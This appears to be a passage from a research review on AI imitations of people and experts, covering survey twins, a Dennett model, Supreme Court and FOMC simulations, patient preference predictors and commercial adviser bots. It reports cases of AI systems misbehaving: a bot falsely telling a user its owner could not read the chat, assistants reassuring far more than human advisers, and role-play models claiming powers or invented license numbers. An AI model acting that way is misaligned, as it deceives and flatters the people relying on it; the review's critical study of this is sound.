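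Several studies have tried giving twins more relevant information. Zhang and Ma had twins fill in personality questionnaires and found that those given only earlier answers related to the traits being tested did nearly as well as those given the full record. Twins given demographic facts did much worse. Jia and colleagues supplemented a profile with the earlier answers most similar in meaning to each new question, but this raised GPT-5.4's exact matches by only one percentage point. Their personas came closest to the real distributions of answers on family, politics and religion. They were further off on leisure, personality and social life, where answers depend more on personal experience.

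*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* reports a larger gain on a narrower task, 40 yes-or-no questions about buying a product at a given price. In place of each person's full record, a small model received their answers to seven earlier questions, four about restraint in spending and three about liking distinctive brands, plus a written rule for when each answer should count. Its accuracy on new people and new products rose from 57% to 62%. People agreed with their own earlier decisions 85% of the time. Larger models with the full record did no better than the small model with seven answers. But the system had developed its rule by checking predictions against 20 other people's purchase decisions, so the gain may not come entirely from using more relevant answers. The 62% is also hard to judge without knowing how often people answered no, because if they did so 62% of the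 time, always predicting no would be just as accurate.

The same team tested which kinds of information matter. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rewrote the records of 100 people as three profiles: the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 points over the raw record on two small models. Most of the gain came from the profile of values, which covers budgets, attitudes to risk and what the person would pay for other things. Adding it to the other two profiles improved accuracy on the purchase questions by 3.4 points on one model and 2.6 on the other. The profile of how people make decisions produced no significant overall gain, which is discouraging for attempts to capture an adviser's judgment by describing how the adviser thinks. However, adding a profile also makes the persona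 longer, and the study did not control for length.

Park and colleagues' GSS twins, which had their people's answers to many neighboring questions, are probably the best argument for collecting data close to the question. But they were tested on a different survey, with different models and a different measure, so closeness is only one of several possible explanations for their success. A proper test would give one twin of each person information close to the target questions and another twin an equal amount of remote information, then compare how well each predicted the person's deviations. None of these studies did that, so we don't know how much a builder would gain by interviewing an adviser about the exact kind of problem the imitation will face.

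### Personality from Facebook posts

The same scoring problem arises when the persona consists of a person's own writing. In the November 2026 study *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, four models read the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person, and answered a 60-question personality test as those people. The test scores five traits from 1 to 5. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, which looks good next to the main baseline's 0.68.

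That baseline, however, was a random draw from the scores of a large population. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by about 1.4 times as much on average as predicting the mean, so a model can beat it by giving everyone a typical score. Comparing the same model's error with and without the posts is more informative. Without them, GPT-4's error was 0.58, so the posts helped a little. Gemma, a much smaller model, had an error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, but Gemma's error on that trait was only 0.57 without any posts.

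GPT-4's accuracy on openness was also uneven. It was good on average, but the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these Facebook users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that tends to predict high openness would be right about most of them and badly wrong about the rest. Giving GPT-4 more of a person's text didn't steadily reduce the error.

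The researchers also gave the models each person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then answered convincingly for people high or low in extraversion and neuroticism, but less consistently on the other traits. The three smaller models often drifted back toward typical answers for people at one extreme or the other. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, at least for those models, because they didn't reliably act on a correct, explicit description. All four models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

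### What a claim of fidelity should report

Anyone who claims that an imitation matches its person should also report the score from guessing each question's average answer, or its most common answer if only exact matches count, because a high percentage means little without that baseline. They should report the correlation across people within each question as well, since pooled figures can hide large differences between questions. The 10.8% for ANES, for example, combines good predictions of ideology with almost useless ones of patriotism. Finally, they should retest people to establish the ceiling, and compare each score with the ceiling on the same measure. For the Twin-2K-500 twins, an accuracy of 72.7 should be compared with a retest score of 81.6, and a de-meaned *R*² of 5.3% with a ceiling of 61.2%.

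This is harder for someone building an imitation of a single adviser, because a correlation across people requires more than one person. The builder could ask several advisers with similar backgrounds the same questions and check whether the imitation's answers match its own adviser's more often than the others'. The adviser would also have to answer some of the questions twice, a few weeks apart, so that the builder doesn't mistake the adviser's changes of mind for the imitation's errors.

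## Can a model reproduce an expert's judgment?

Most digital twins represent ordinary people answering questions they may never have thought about. An expert might be easier to imitate. Philosophers defend their positions in print for decades, judges explain their votes in written opinions, and central bankers give speeches about interest rates. If imitations are better when they draw on material close to the question, imitations of experts should be among the best.

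Researchers have tested AI imitations of specific people by checking whether others mistake the imitation's words for the person's, whether it predicts the person's decisions, and whether it gives the person's reasons. Imitations can fairly often fool people who know the person. The evidence that imitations predict the person's decisions is much weaker, and there is very little evidence on whether they give the person's reasons.

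### Fooling people who know the person

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which made up most of his work. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, which answered each one four times. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's philosophy were right 51% of the time and readers of a philosophy blog 48%, while people with no special knowledge did about as well as chance.

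The experts chose the real answer 51% of the time and the average imitation about 12% of the time, since their wrong choices were spread over four imitations per question. So they could clearly tell a difference. Some of the model's answers also plainly misstated Dennett's views. But GPT-3 is a very old model, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' results with novelists suggest that fine-tuning a newer one would produce a more convincing imitation of Dennett.

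One question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. The model answered that some existing robots already have them, and 11 of the 25 experts mistook this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose Dennett's actual answer, that today's machines have no beliefs and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby.

The experts had good reason for their choice. As Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Dennett was famous in the 1970s and 1980s for arguing that something has beliefs if people can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational believer. By that standard, chess computers have beliefs. Dennett became much more skeptical about AI late in life, but he wrote far less about that, so the model's answer and the experts' choice both reflected his earlier view.

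The same answer therefore fooled readers but failed to predict what Dennett thought. The model did not lack material, since Dennett had written about machine minds for decades, but most of that writing pointed to an answhe no longer gave. Someone who consulted the imitation for advice about AI would have received advice that reflected his earlier views.

A builder can give recent writing more weight, but Schwitzgebel warns that putting too much weight on a small amount of text can make a model unstable. Another philosopher suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Byrnes similarly argues that a frozen imitation can't learn as the person does. Bhavya Sharma, a student who built an imitation of Schwitzgebel, describes a tradeoff between fidelity and novelty. An imitation can only quote the record if it never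 departs from it, but it stops sounding like the person if it departs too freely.

Imitations can sometimes fool even people who know the person being imitated. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private messages. They had 114 acquaintances, including friends and relatives, chat by text for three minutes with either the person or an imitation. The best imitation, a small Llama model with an adapter fine-tuned on the person's messages and a memory that summarized their past conversations, passed as the person in 44.44% of conversations. The best imitation made by prompting alone used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed in 25%. The real people passed in only 70.53%, so participants mistook them for imitations almost 30% of the time.

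Fine-tuning mattered much more than memory. Without the memory, the same Llama model still passed 42.11% of the time, which was well within the margin of error of its pass rate with the memory. The memory made conversations about the person's own life more convincing but slightly worsened the style of casual ones, because the model sometimes inserted remembered details where they didn't fit.

These conversations were about subjects such as favorite vacations and whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they tested manner and personal knowledge, not difficult decisions. People who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, but being close to the person made no significant difference, so knowing how the person texts was what helped. The fine-tuned models also sometimes changed their opinion halfway through a chat, which a friend may overlook in three minutes of small talk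 but which would be a serious fault in an adviser.

### Predicting how judges vote

The US Supreme Court offers a better test of judgment, because nine named people vote on nearly every case. Someone who knows nothing about the justices can predict the outcome of most cases by guessing that the petitioner, the party that appealed to the Court, will win, so a useful imitation of a justice has to do better than that. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) gives a reversal rate of about 60%, and the newsletter Legalytics reports that petitioners have historically won 66% of the time or more.

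Statistical models can predict Supreme Court justices' votes without using a language model. The model in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) correctly predicted 70.9% of more than 68,000 votes cast between 1953 and 2013, using only information available before each decision. A later version, described in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), outperformed every baseline it was tested against, both for individual justices and for the Court as a whole.

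*A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* came closer to modeling individuals. It fitted a separate model to each justice's behavior at oral argument, where justices question the lawyers, and predicted 73% of votes in the terms from 1998 to 2015. The models were generally more accurate for justices with more past arguments. This is some of the clearest evidence that a longer record of a person's behavior helps. However, the models learned how each justice's questions relate to that justice's votes and contained no legal knowledge.

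In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) trained nine language models to imitate Supreme Court justices, each on the opinions one justice had written, and tested them together on 96 real cases from 2010 to 2016. They predicted the Court's decisions better than chance, but so does always siding with the petitioner. These were small, early models, and a current one trained on the same opinions might do much better.

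Newer language models have mostly forecast the Court's decisions directly, without imitating each justice. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term started, so its decisions could not have been in their original training data. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance.

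Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a less formal test, in which the writer of a book about the Court gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case in the 2024–25 term. The model predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous and 42% would split 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and only 15% split 6–3. When a case had any political element, the model tended to predict that the justices would divide along ideological lines.

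Simulated voters have the same fault. Their opinions follow party lines more closely than real voters' do. The fault would be hard to notice in an imitation of a justice, because one that always votes with the justice's ideological side will get many famous cases right, and most people would check it on those cases. Its mistakes will be in the less political cases, where the justice's own reading of a statute decides the vote.

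None of these studies shows that a language model imitating a particular justice predicts that justice's votes better than a simple statistical model does.

### Predicting interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the main US interest rate and normally has twelve voting members. For *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) used GPT-4o to imitate each member, based on a biography, known policy leanings and recent speeches. Before a simulated meeting, the imitations received the economic data available at the time, the current interest rate and the committee's previous statement. Each recommended a rate. They then debated the economy and the rate, and voted on a proposal from the imitated chair.

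The researchers ran this for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. The table compares the results with three baselines. Errors are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and "direction" means correctly predicting a rise, a cut or no change.

| Predictor | Average error, all meetings | Direction correct, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction correct, 74 meetings with a change |
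|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same imitations' opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| No change, every time | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The imitated committee easily beat the Taylor rule, a standard formula that derives an interest rate from economic conditions. A formula that combined the imitations' first opinions did about as well as the committee, so the discussion added nothing to accuracy, though it did reduce dissent.

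GPT-4o could have learned many of these outcomes in training. When the researchers asked it for them, it correctly recalled the rate change at 97.2% of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that recall doesn't explain the results. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020. The average error was also similar for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ends in October 2023 (8.2 basis points) and the 22 after (9.1 basis points).

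But the later meetings were easier to predict. Over those 22 meetings, the committee cut the rate six times, from 5.375% to 3.625%, and never raised it. Predicting no change every time would have been wrong by 175 basis points in total, or 8.0 per meeting, slightly better than the imitated committee's 9.1. For the earlier meetings, the no-change forecast would have had an average error of about 13.1, much worse than the imitated committee's 8.2. So the imitated committee had a lower average error than this simplest baseline only in the period whose outcomes the model could have learned.

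This doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. Six cuts are too few to settle the matter, and a forecast of no change misses every cut. The imitated committee also did relatively badly from 2015 to 2019, well before the cutoff, so it may have trouble when policy is about to change direction. But the similar errors before and after the cutoff are weaker evidence than they first appear.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also recorded forecasts for two meetings in 2026 before they took place. The imitated committee predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the real committee left the rate unchanged both times. A corrected version of the system gets both right, but only in hindsight. The researchers planned to publish their forecasts before each later meeting and compare them with prediction markets, which is a much better test.

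Even a perfect forecast of the committee's rate would not show that each imitation decides as the real member would, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reached 93.75% accuracy on the 2023 and 2024 meetings with three simulated members, who seem to represent types of official rather than named people. Predicting the committee's decision apparently doesn't require imitating specific members such as Jerome Powell.

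Kazinnik and Sinclair's imitations differ from one another. In a simulated period of high inflation and rising unemployment, the researchers filled four of the twelve seats with former members who had favored high rates, then with four who had favored low ones. The interest rate at the end of the year differed by 168 basis points between the two cases. But much of the difference between imitations may come from broad labels, such as "favors low rates". For the April 2026 meeting, five imitations with moderate personas all recommended 3.62% in every run, and most of the others stayed close to 3.4% or 3.9%, depending on whether the persona favored low or high rates. Real officials with the same general leaning disagree about particular data, and an imitation would have to reproduce those disagreements to capture more than an official's general leaning.

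Kevin Warsh, who was nominated to succeed Powell as chair, was harder to label. He had spent years warning about inflation but had recently argued for lower rates. In an earlier, simpler version of the system, his imitation recommended a cut. With a more detailed persona, it recommended 3.64%, which meant leaving the rate alone. The system gives recent speeches the most weight, as Schwitzgebel suggests for Dennett, but the builder has to decide how much, and the imitation's recommendation may depend on that choice.

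### Predicting what a patient would want

When patients are too ill to decide about their own treatment, doctors usually ask a relative to decide. In many countries the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. A model imitating the patient that could do this reliably would be valuable, and it would not have to be very accurate to do better than relatives.

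*Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives were wrong about patients' treatment preferences about a third of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls relatives no more reliable than chance. Discussing preferences in advance seems to help less than one would hope. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which relatives who had talked with the patient about end-of-life care were less likely to say they didn't know what the patient wanted, but were not significantly more accurate.

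One baseline is to predict what most people would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested such a rule on the scenarios that earlier studies had used to test relatives. Later proposals would add facts such as the patient's age and sex. Brian Earp and colleagues, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, think such a predictor might well be more accurate than most relatives but would fail patients with unusual preferences. They therefore propose a personalized language model, trained on what the patient has written and chosen. Given a comatose woman's medical situation, for example, it would predict whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding.

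*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with an agent that makes choices about future medical care on a person's behalf. Participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time. The project page for NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which is developing the idea further at the National University of Singapore, gives the same figure for its early prototype. The figure looks better than the relatives' record, but the two may not be comparable. Relatives have to guess the patient's choice, while participants seem to have judged answers the agent showed them, and people can agree with a reasonable suggestion they wouldn't have made themselves.

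Other studies do use blind prediction. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of patients' choices between treatments, which Cheng called comparable to relatives' accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then stopped improving.

In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two donor kidneys, which differed in how soon they would be available and how long they would work. GPT-4 correctly predicted another of the patient's choices 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. But the 605 patients were synthetic. The researchers generated their choices with a statistical model fitted to real patients, and real people are probably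 less consistent. Seeing four more choices added only 4.5 percentage points, so much of the accuracy may come from preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is less encouraging. It tested whether language models could predict how particular people would allocate kidneys, with and without seeing 20 of the person's earlier decisions. Including those decisions improved the predictions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of the person's other choices, or 76% when people could also be undecided, so the decisions contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues found that a simple regression made better use of survey records than the twins did. An imitation of someone with a long record of similar decisions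 may need a statistical model fitted to those decisions, with the language model used mainly to explain the result.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani objects to personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) altogether. If a patient has written something that bears directly on the decision, such as a remark about life support, people can rely on that and don't need a predictor. If the patient hasn't, the model can still produce text that resembles the patient's, but that is a different task from predicting a medical choice.

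The objection is strongest at the two extremes. Between them, a person may have left hundreds of indirect clues that no relative has time to read. A model could infer many more answers from Park and colleagues' interviews than the participants had stated, and the same might be true of a patient's messages. A predictor could also find the relevant remark among ten years of email, which would be useful even if a doctor then relied on the remark rather than the prediction. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues add that relatives now have to make stressful decisions that they often get wrong. That is a reason to try the predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor works.

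A model that predicts what patients would want may be impossible to test on the patients it is meant for. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that after patients lose the ability to decide, there is no correct answer to compare with the prediction. Researchers can ask healthy people about imagined illnesses, but serious illness can change what people want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A model could match everything a patient said when well and still be wrong about what the patient wants once ill. Relatives have the same problem, but they can see how the patient has reacted to the illness so far.

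### Matching the reasons

A correct prediction doesn't show that an imitation has a person's judgment. A rule that always predicts a win for the petitioner is right about most Supreme Court decisions, yet it involves no judgment. An adviser's client usually needs to hear which facts the adviser would consider important and where the plan is weak.

The questions a justice asks at oral argument show what the justice considers doubtful about a case, so predicting them is a reasonable test of whether a model can reproduce the justice's judgment. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models read the facts of a case and the argument so far, then write what a named justice would say next. They wanted to give lawyers who can't afford a practice hearing with former judges something similar. They used 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Some models received only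 the justice's name, some also received a description of the justice's philosophy and politics, and some could search the case documents and the justice's past votes.

*Facts & Fictions* (Princeton CITP, 2026) uses 20 measures to evaluate simulated questions from the justices, because there is no single correct question to compare them with. People often found the simulated questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real arguments. This is the most encouraging result on whether models can reproduce an expert's reasons, but it mostly concerns the Court as a group. For each lawyer's opening statement, the models wrote questions for all nine justices, three times each, and the list of issues came from the whole discussion that followed, so a model could raise every issue and still assign them to the wrong justices.

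The simulated questions were also less varied than real ones, and the models were too agreeable. To test for agreeableness, the researchers rewrote some of the lawyers' last remarks so that any real justice would object. In the rewritten remarks, the lawyer was rude to the Court, said something political that the justice was known to oppose, or suddenly argued for the other side. The models often failed to push back as a justice would. Zhang and colleagues point out that a simpler evaluation would have missed these faults, because the questions look realistic when people read them one at a time.

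A lawyer could still use such a model to prepare. It would probably raise most of the issues that matter, and an extra question does no harm. But if the model's imitation of Justice Kagan seems satisfied with an answer, the lawyer has learned very little about whether the real Justice Kagan would be.

Researchers could better test an imitation's reasons by using experts who eventually publish their own. The Federal Reserve releases FOMC members' prepared statements after five years, so researchers could compare each imitation's statements for a meeting with the real member's. A current model may already have been trained on the older statements, so Supreme Court opinions would make a cleaner test. Before a decision comes out, researchers would collect a vote and the main ground for it from an imitation of each justice. Lawyers who don't know which imitation wrote which answer could then try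 to match the answers to the justices' published opinions. If the lawyers could match answers only to the justices' ideological side, the imitations would have learned the justices' politics but not much of their judgment.

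## What goes wrong when a simulated adviser replaces a real one?

People already take advice from imitations that have passed no such test. The Straits Times reports that Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a popular product management podcast, sends some people who want his advice to his imitation, Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. The executive coach Alisa Cohn recommends her imitation to people who can't afford her fee, and the retail analyst Greg Buzek charges $30 a month for his. Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* (2026) describes paid imitations of Robbins and other self-help authors that their sellers pitch as cheaper than therapy. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) reports that LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and Zoom's chief executive Eric Yuan have made imitations of themselves.

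The clearest gains are easier access and lower cost. Cohn used to refer people who couldn't afford her to her podcast and book, so for them the imitation replaces those, not an hour with her. Imitations also help with rehearsal. In an online boot camp for founders, Harvard Business School lets students practice their pitches on video avatars of its professors before they face a real investor. An avatar that asks reasonable questions is useful there even if the professor would have asked different ones. But most of these accounts come from people who make or sell the imitations, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice is good. Rachitsky, for example, advises Delphi, whose software he used to build Lennybot.

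Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School who teaches more than 500 students a year, tried offering students meetings with his AI imitation instead of with him, but it went badly. "They actually want to meet me," he told the newspaper.

### A generic answer under a specific name

Sarah Kessler, who wrote the Straits Times article, asked Lennybot how to launch a peanut brittle company. When it asked who her customers were, she said children, and it replied that she was really selling to their parents. That advice is sensible, but many business advisers would have given it, and a chatbot with no persona might have too.

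Digital twins of ordinary people measurably stay close to the base model's usual answer, and a little evidence suggests that imitations of experts do too. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used models to classify what tutors say to students. In a preliminary test, they gave the models the personas of real experts, and the labels depended more on the model than on the expert it was imitating.

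A longer description of the person doesn't reliably help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared personas that gave someone's age, gender and education with personas that also gave a decision style. In three models, the extra detail brought the average pair of personas 3% to 16% closer together. In *More Is Not More* (2026), personas did widen the range of opinions on all seven models, and the simplest ones widened it most. But an answer can differ from the model's generic one without being any closer to what the person would say.

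Builders can easily check for this failure by asking the same model the same question without the persona. If the two answers match, the person's name has probably only made the advice seem more credible.

### Positions the person never took

An Axios reporter asked the imitation of Dara Ladjevardian, Delphi's chief executive, whether the real Ladjevardian had access to their chat. It said no, the chat was private. Ladjevardian himself then said that he could read such chats and that the wrong answer was probably a bug. An employee who believed the imitation could have told it something without realizing that the boss could read it.

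No adviser's record covers everything clients ask, but an imitation will usually answer anyway, in the same voice it uses for opinions the adviser has repeated for years. The base model often has knowledge that the person lacks, so a model imitating an ancient Roman may explain Python. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-playing models, separates two causes of such answers: the model may fail to detect the limit of its character's knowledge, or it may detect the limit and answer anyway.

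Models playing a character often use information the character doesn't have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 480 scenes that each contained a fact hidden from one character. A second version of each scene, with a different hidden fact, showed how often a model would mention the fact by guessing. Eleven open-weight models, the kind anyone can download, used speech their character couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, yet most of them could state correctly what the character had heard. Five of six commercial models rarely made this mistake, but changing the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points.

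Leaving the hidden fact out of the prompt solved the problem, but nobody can leave out what the base model learned in pretraining. An imitation of a retired tax lawyer may therefore apply a law passed after she stopped practicing and present the result as her view.

Zhang's characters are fictional, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how often an imitation of a real adviser invents a position. Measuring that would require checking each doubtful answer with the real adviser.

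### Old views and missing knowledge

An imitation can give the wrong answer even to a question the person has addressed. The imitation of Daniel Dennett, for example, gave a view about robots that he no longer held. Some of this drift may be unavoidable. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues that even a perfect copy would start to diverge from the person at once because the two would have different experiences, much as identical twins do. More worryingly, it conjectures that a system that never bears the consequences of its mistakes won't develop the caution that people learn from theirs. *AI YOU Town* (2026) argues that an imitation of a real person has to model how their preferences change, whereas a fictional character's traits can stay fixed. The papers' claims are arguments, and the Dennett case is only one example.

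A living adviser can keep supplying new material for an imitation, but a former employee usually won't. *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that staff at a video game media company in Shandong, China, put questions to an avatar of a former colleague. Such an avatar might still explain an old decision, but its answers about what to do now will get worse as the company changes. A builder with a cooperative adviser could measure this decline by asking the adviser and the imitation the same questions every few months.

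Much of what an adviser knows never enters the record. Suppose a city official has just told Khosrowshahi, in confidence, that the city will soon drop an expensive rule. He would tell the Uber team to stay in the city. Dara AI has only his past words and the team's figures, so even if it reproduced his judgment perfectly, it might wrongly tell them to leave. No experiment measures how often this happens with real advisers, but there is little doubt that it can happen.

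Giving the imitation private material, as Allaire did with Circle's internal communications, narrows the gap between it and the real person, but the imitation could then reveal confidential information to the wrong people. Allaire knows which employees may hear about a plan that isn't public yet, and someone has to build that discretion into his imitation.

### Agreement where the person would object

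Good advisers sometimes tell people they are wrong, but current assistants seldom do. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human advice on 1,280 situations from Reddit with advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judging model classified 46.2% of the human replies as supportive and reassuring, versus 91.3% to 99.8% of the replies from each AI model. The tendency to reassure seems to come largely from post-training. In a small OLMo-3 model, the share of reassuring replies rose from 26.9% in the pretrained version to 74.0% in the finished assistant.

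Kumar and colleagues trained models on human replies, which is close to what the builder of an imitation does. The models' replies became as varied as people's, but their advice got worse. In cases where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, they put the ordinary assistant ahead about three times out of four, even when judging what would help most in the long run.

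The researchers got better results when they used the human reply only to guide the approach, let the model write its own words, and then rewarded the model for quality. A second group of raters expected this model's advice to be more helpful in the long run than the assistant's, but also more likely to do harm.

All these models imitated Reddit users in general, so the study can't show how an imitation of one blunt coach would behave. The closest evidence about named people comes from a test of imitated Supreme Court justices, in which the imitations often failed to object to remarks by a lawyer that any real justice would have objected to. Relying on a coach's public record may make an imitation even less critical, because books and podcasts are full of encouragement for everyone, and the coach made the sharpest objections to particular clients in private.

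In *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, Uzzi (2026) warns that leaders who use AI to remove bottlenecks may also lose the dissent that improves their decisions. This is a commentator's argument, but it applies fairly strongly to imitations. A founder who tests a plan on an agreeable imitation of a famous skeptic may end up more confident in it than if she had asked nobody.

### What an adviser does besides answering

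A real adviser also asks questions, sometimes declines to answer, and may call a month later to find out what happened. Asking questions is the easiest of these to copy. Lennybot asked one, and Harvard's avatars ask them too.

A simulated adviser can also decline to give advice, and this may hurt its credibility less than builders fear. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes withheld its advice. Withholding had a more favorable effect on advice acceptance among self-described experts than among other people. The reason is unclear, since the study found too little evidence that these experts had become more confident in the AI.

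Following up requires some ability to act, which a model may claim without having it. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), models playing the role of a water park assistant promised actions such as contacting the police, though they had no way to contact anyone. The paper suggests that a model infers its powers from its role. Models can claim false credentials in the same way. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reports that user-made therapist characters invented license numbers when pressed.

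None of those characters imitated a real person. But a doctor who does phone patients the next day will leave a record full of promises to phone, and a faithful imitation would make the same promises. A patient who expects a call may not look for other help.

Listening is also worth less if nobody acts on what they hear. *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself* (Mattes, 2026) reports that the marketing chief of the payments company Klarna made an imitation of himself that employees could complain to about budget cuts. It can reply to every complaint, but the budget will change only if the complaints reach him and he acts on them. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 managers and workers to imagine workplaces full of such imitations. Both groups feared weaker trust, less informal contact and confusion over who was accountable. These are predictions about imagined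 workplaces, so the effects remain unmeasured.

### Why ten imitations are not ten opinions

Leong's protection against a bad imitation is to consult several. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a number, every adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation *ρ*. The error of their average estimate then has variance

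σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

With independent errors, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is σ² ÷ *n*. The correlated advisers are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide as much information as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. Twenty provide as much as 1.9, and no panel with that correlation can reach 2, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. Even these figures are too high if all the advisers lean the same way on every question, for example by overrating every business plan, because averaging doesn't remove a shared lean and the correlation doesn't measure it.

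Human advisers aren't independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent ones. Spiro measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen, which made the three models together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

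Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while the comparable figure for people was 5.8. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, which should almost never happen with nine independent judges of that quality.

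A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best of them. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Using more accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

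Those panels mixed different base models. A panel of imitations built on one base model is probably even less independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, and had them judge whether some evidence supported a claim. Their errors correlated at about 0.52 to 0.86, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.1 to 1.5 independent judges. Rewriting the roles raised accuracy by five or six points at best, and 49 of 120 test items came out wrong under every version.

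Leong wants the imitations to discuss each decision, but discussion destroys most of their independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while agents that reconsidered their answers alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point on two of the three models. But a client who sees three imitations agree after a discussion has learned little more than one of them could have told her, so she would do better to collect their answers before they talk.

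Assigning roles in a prompt changes a model only superficially, and training a separate adapter for each real person might produce more independent advisers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, since it found that fine-tuning a model to follow personas made the simulated population less varied, and that drawing more personas from the same model didn't help. But it tested fine-tuning for role-play in general, not Leong's method of one adapter per adviser. Builders could use questions with known answers to measure how correlated the advisers in their own panels are, and could spread the advisers over several base models.

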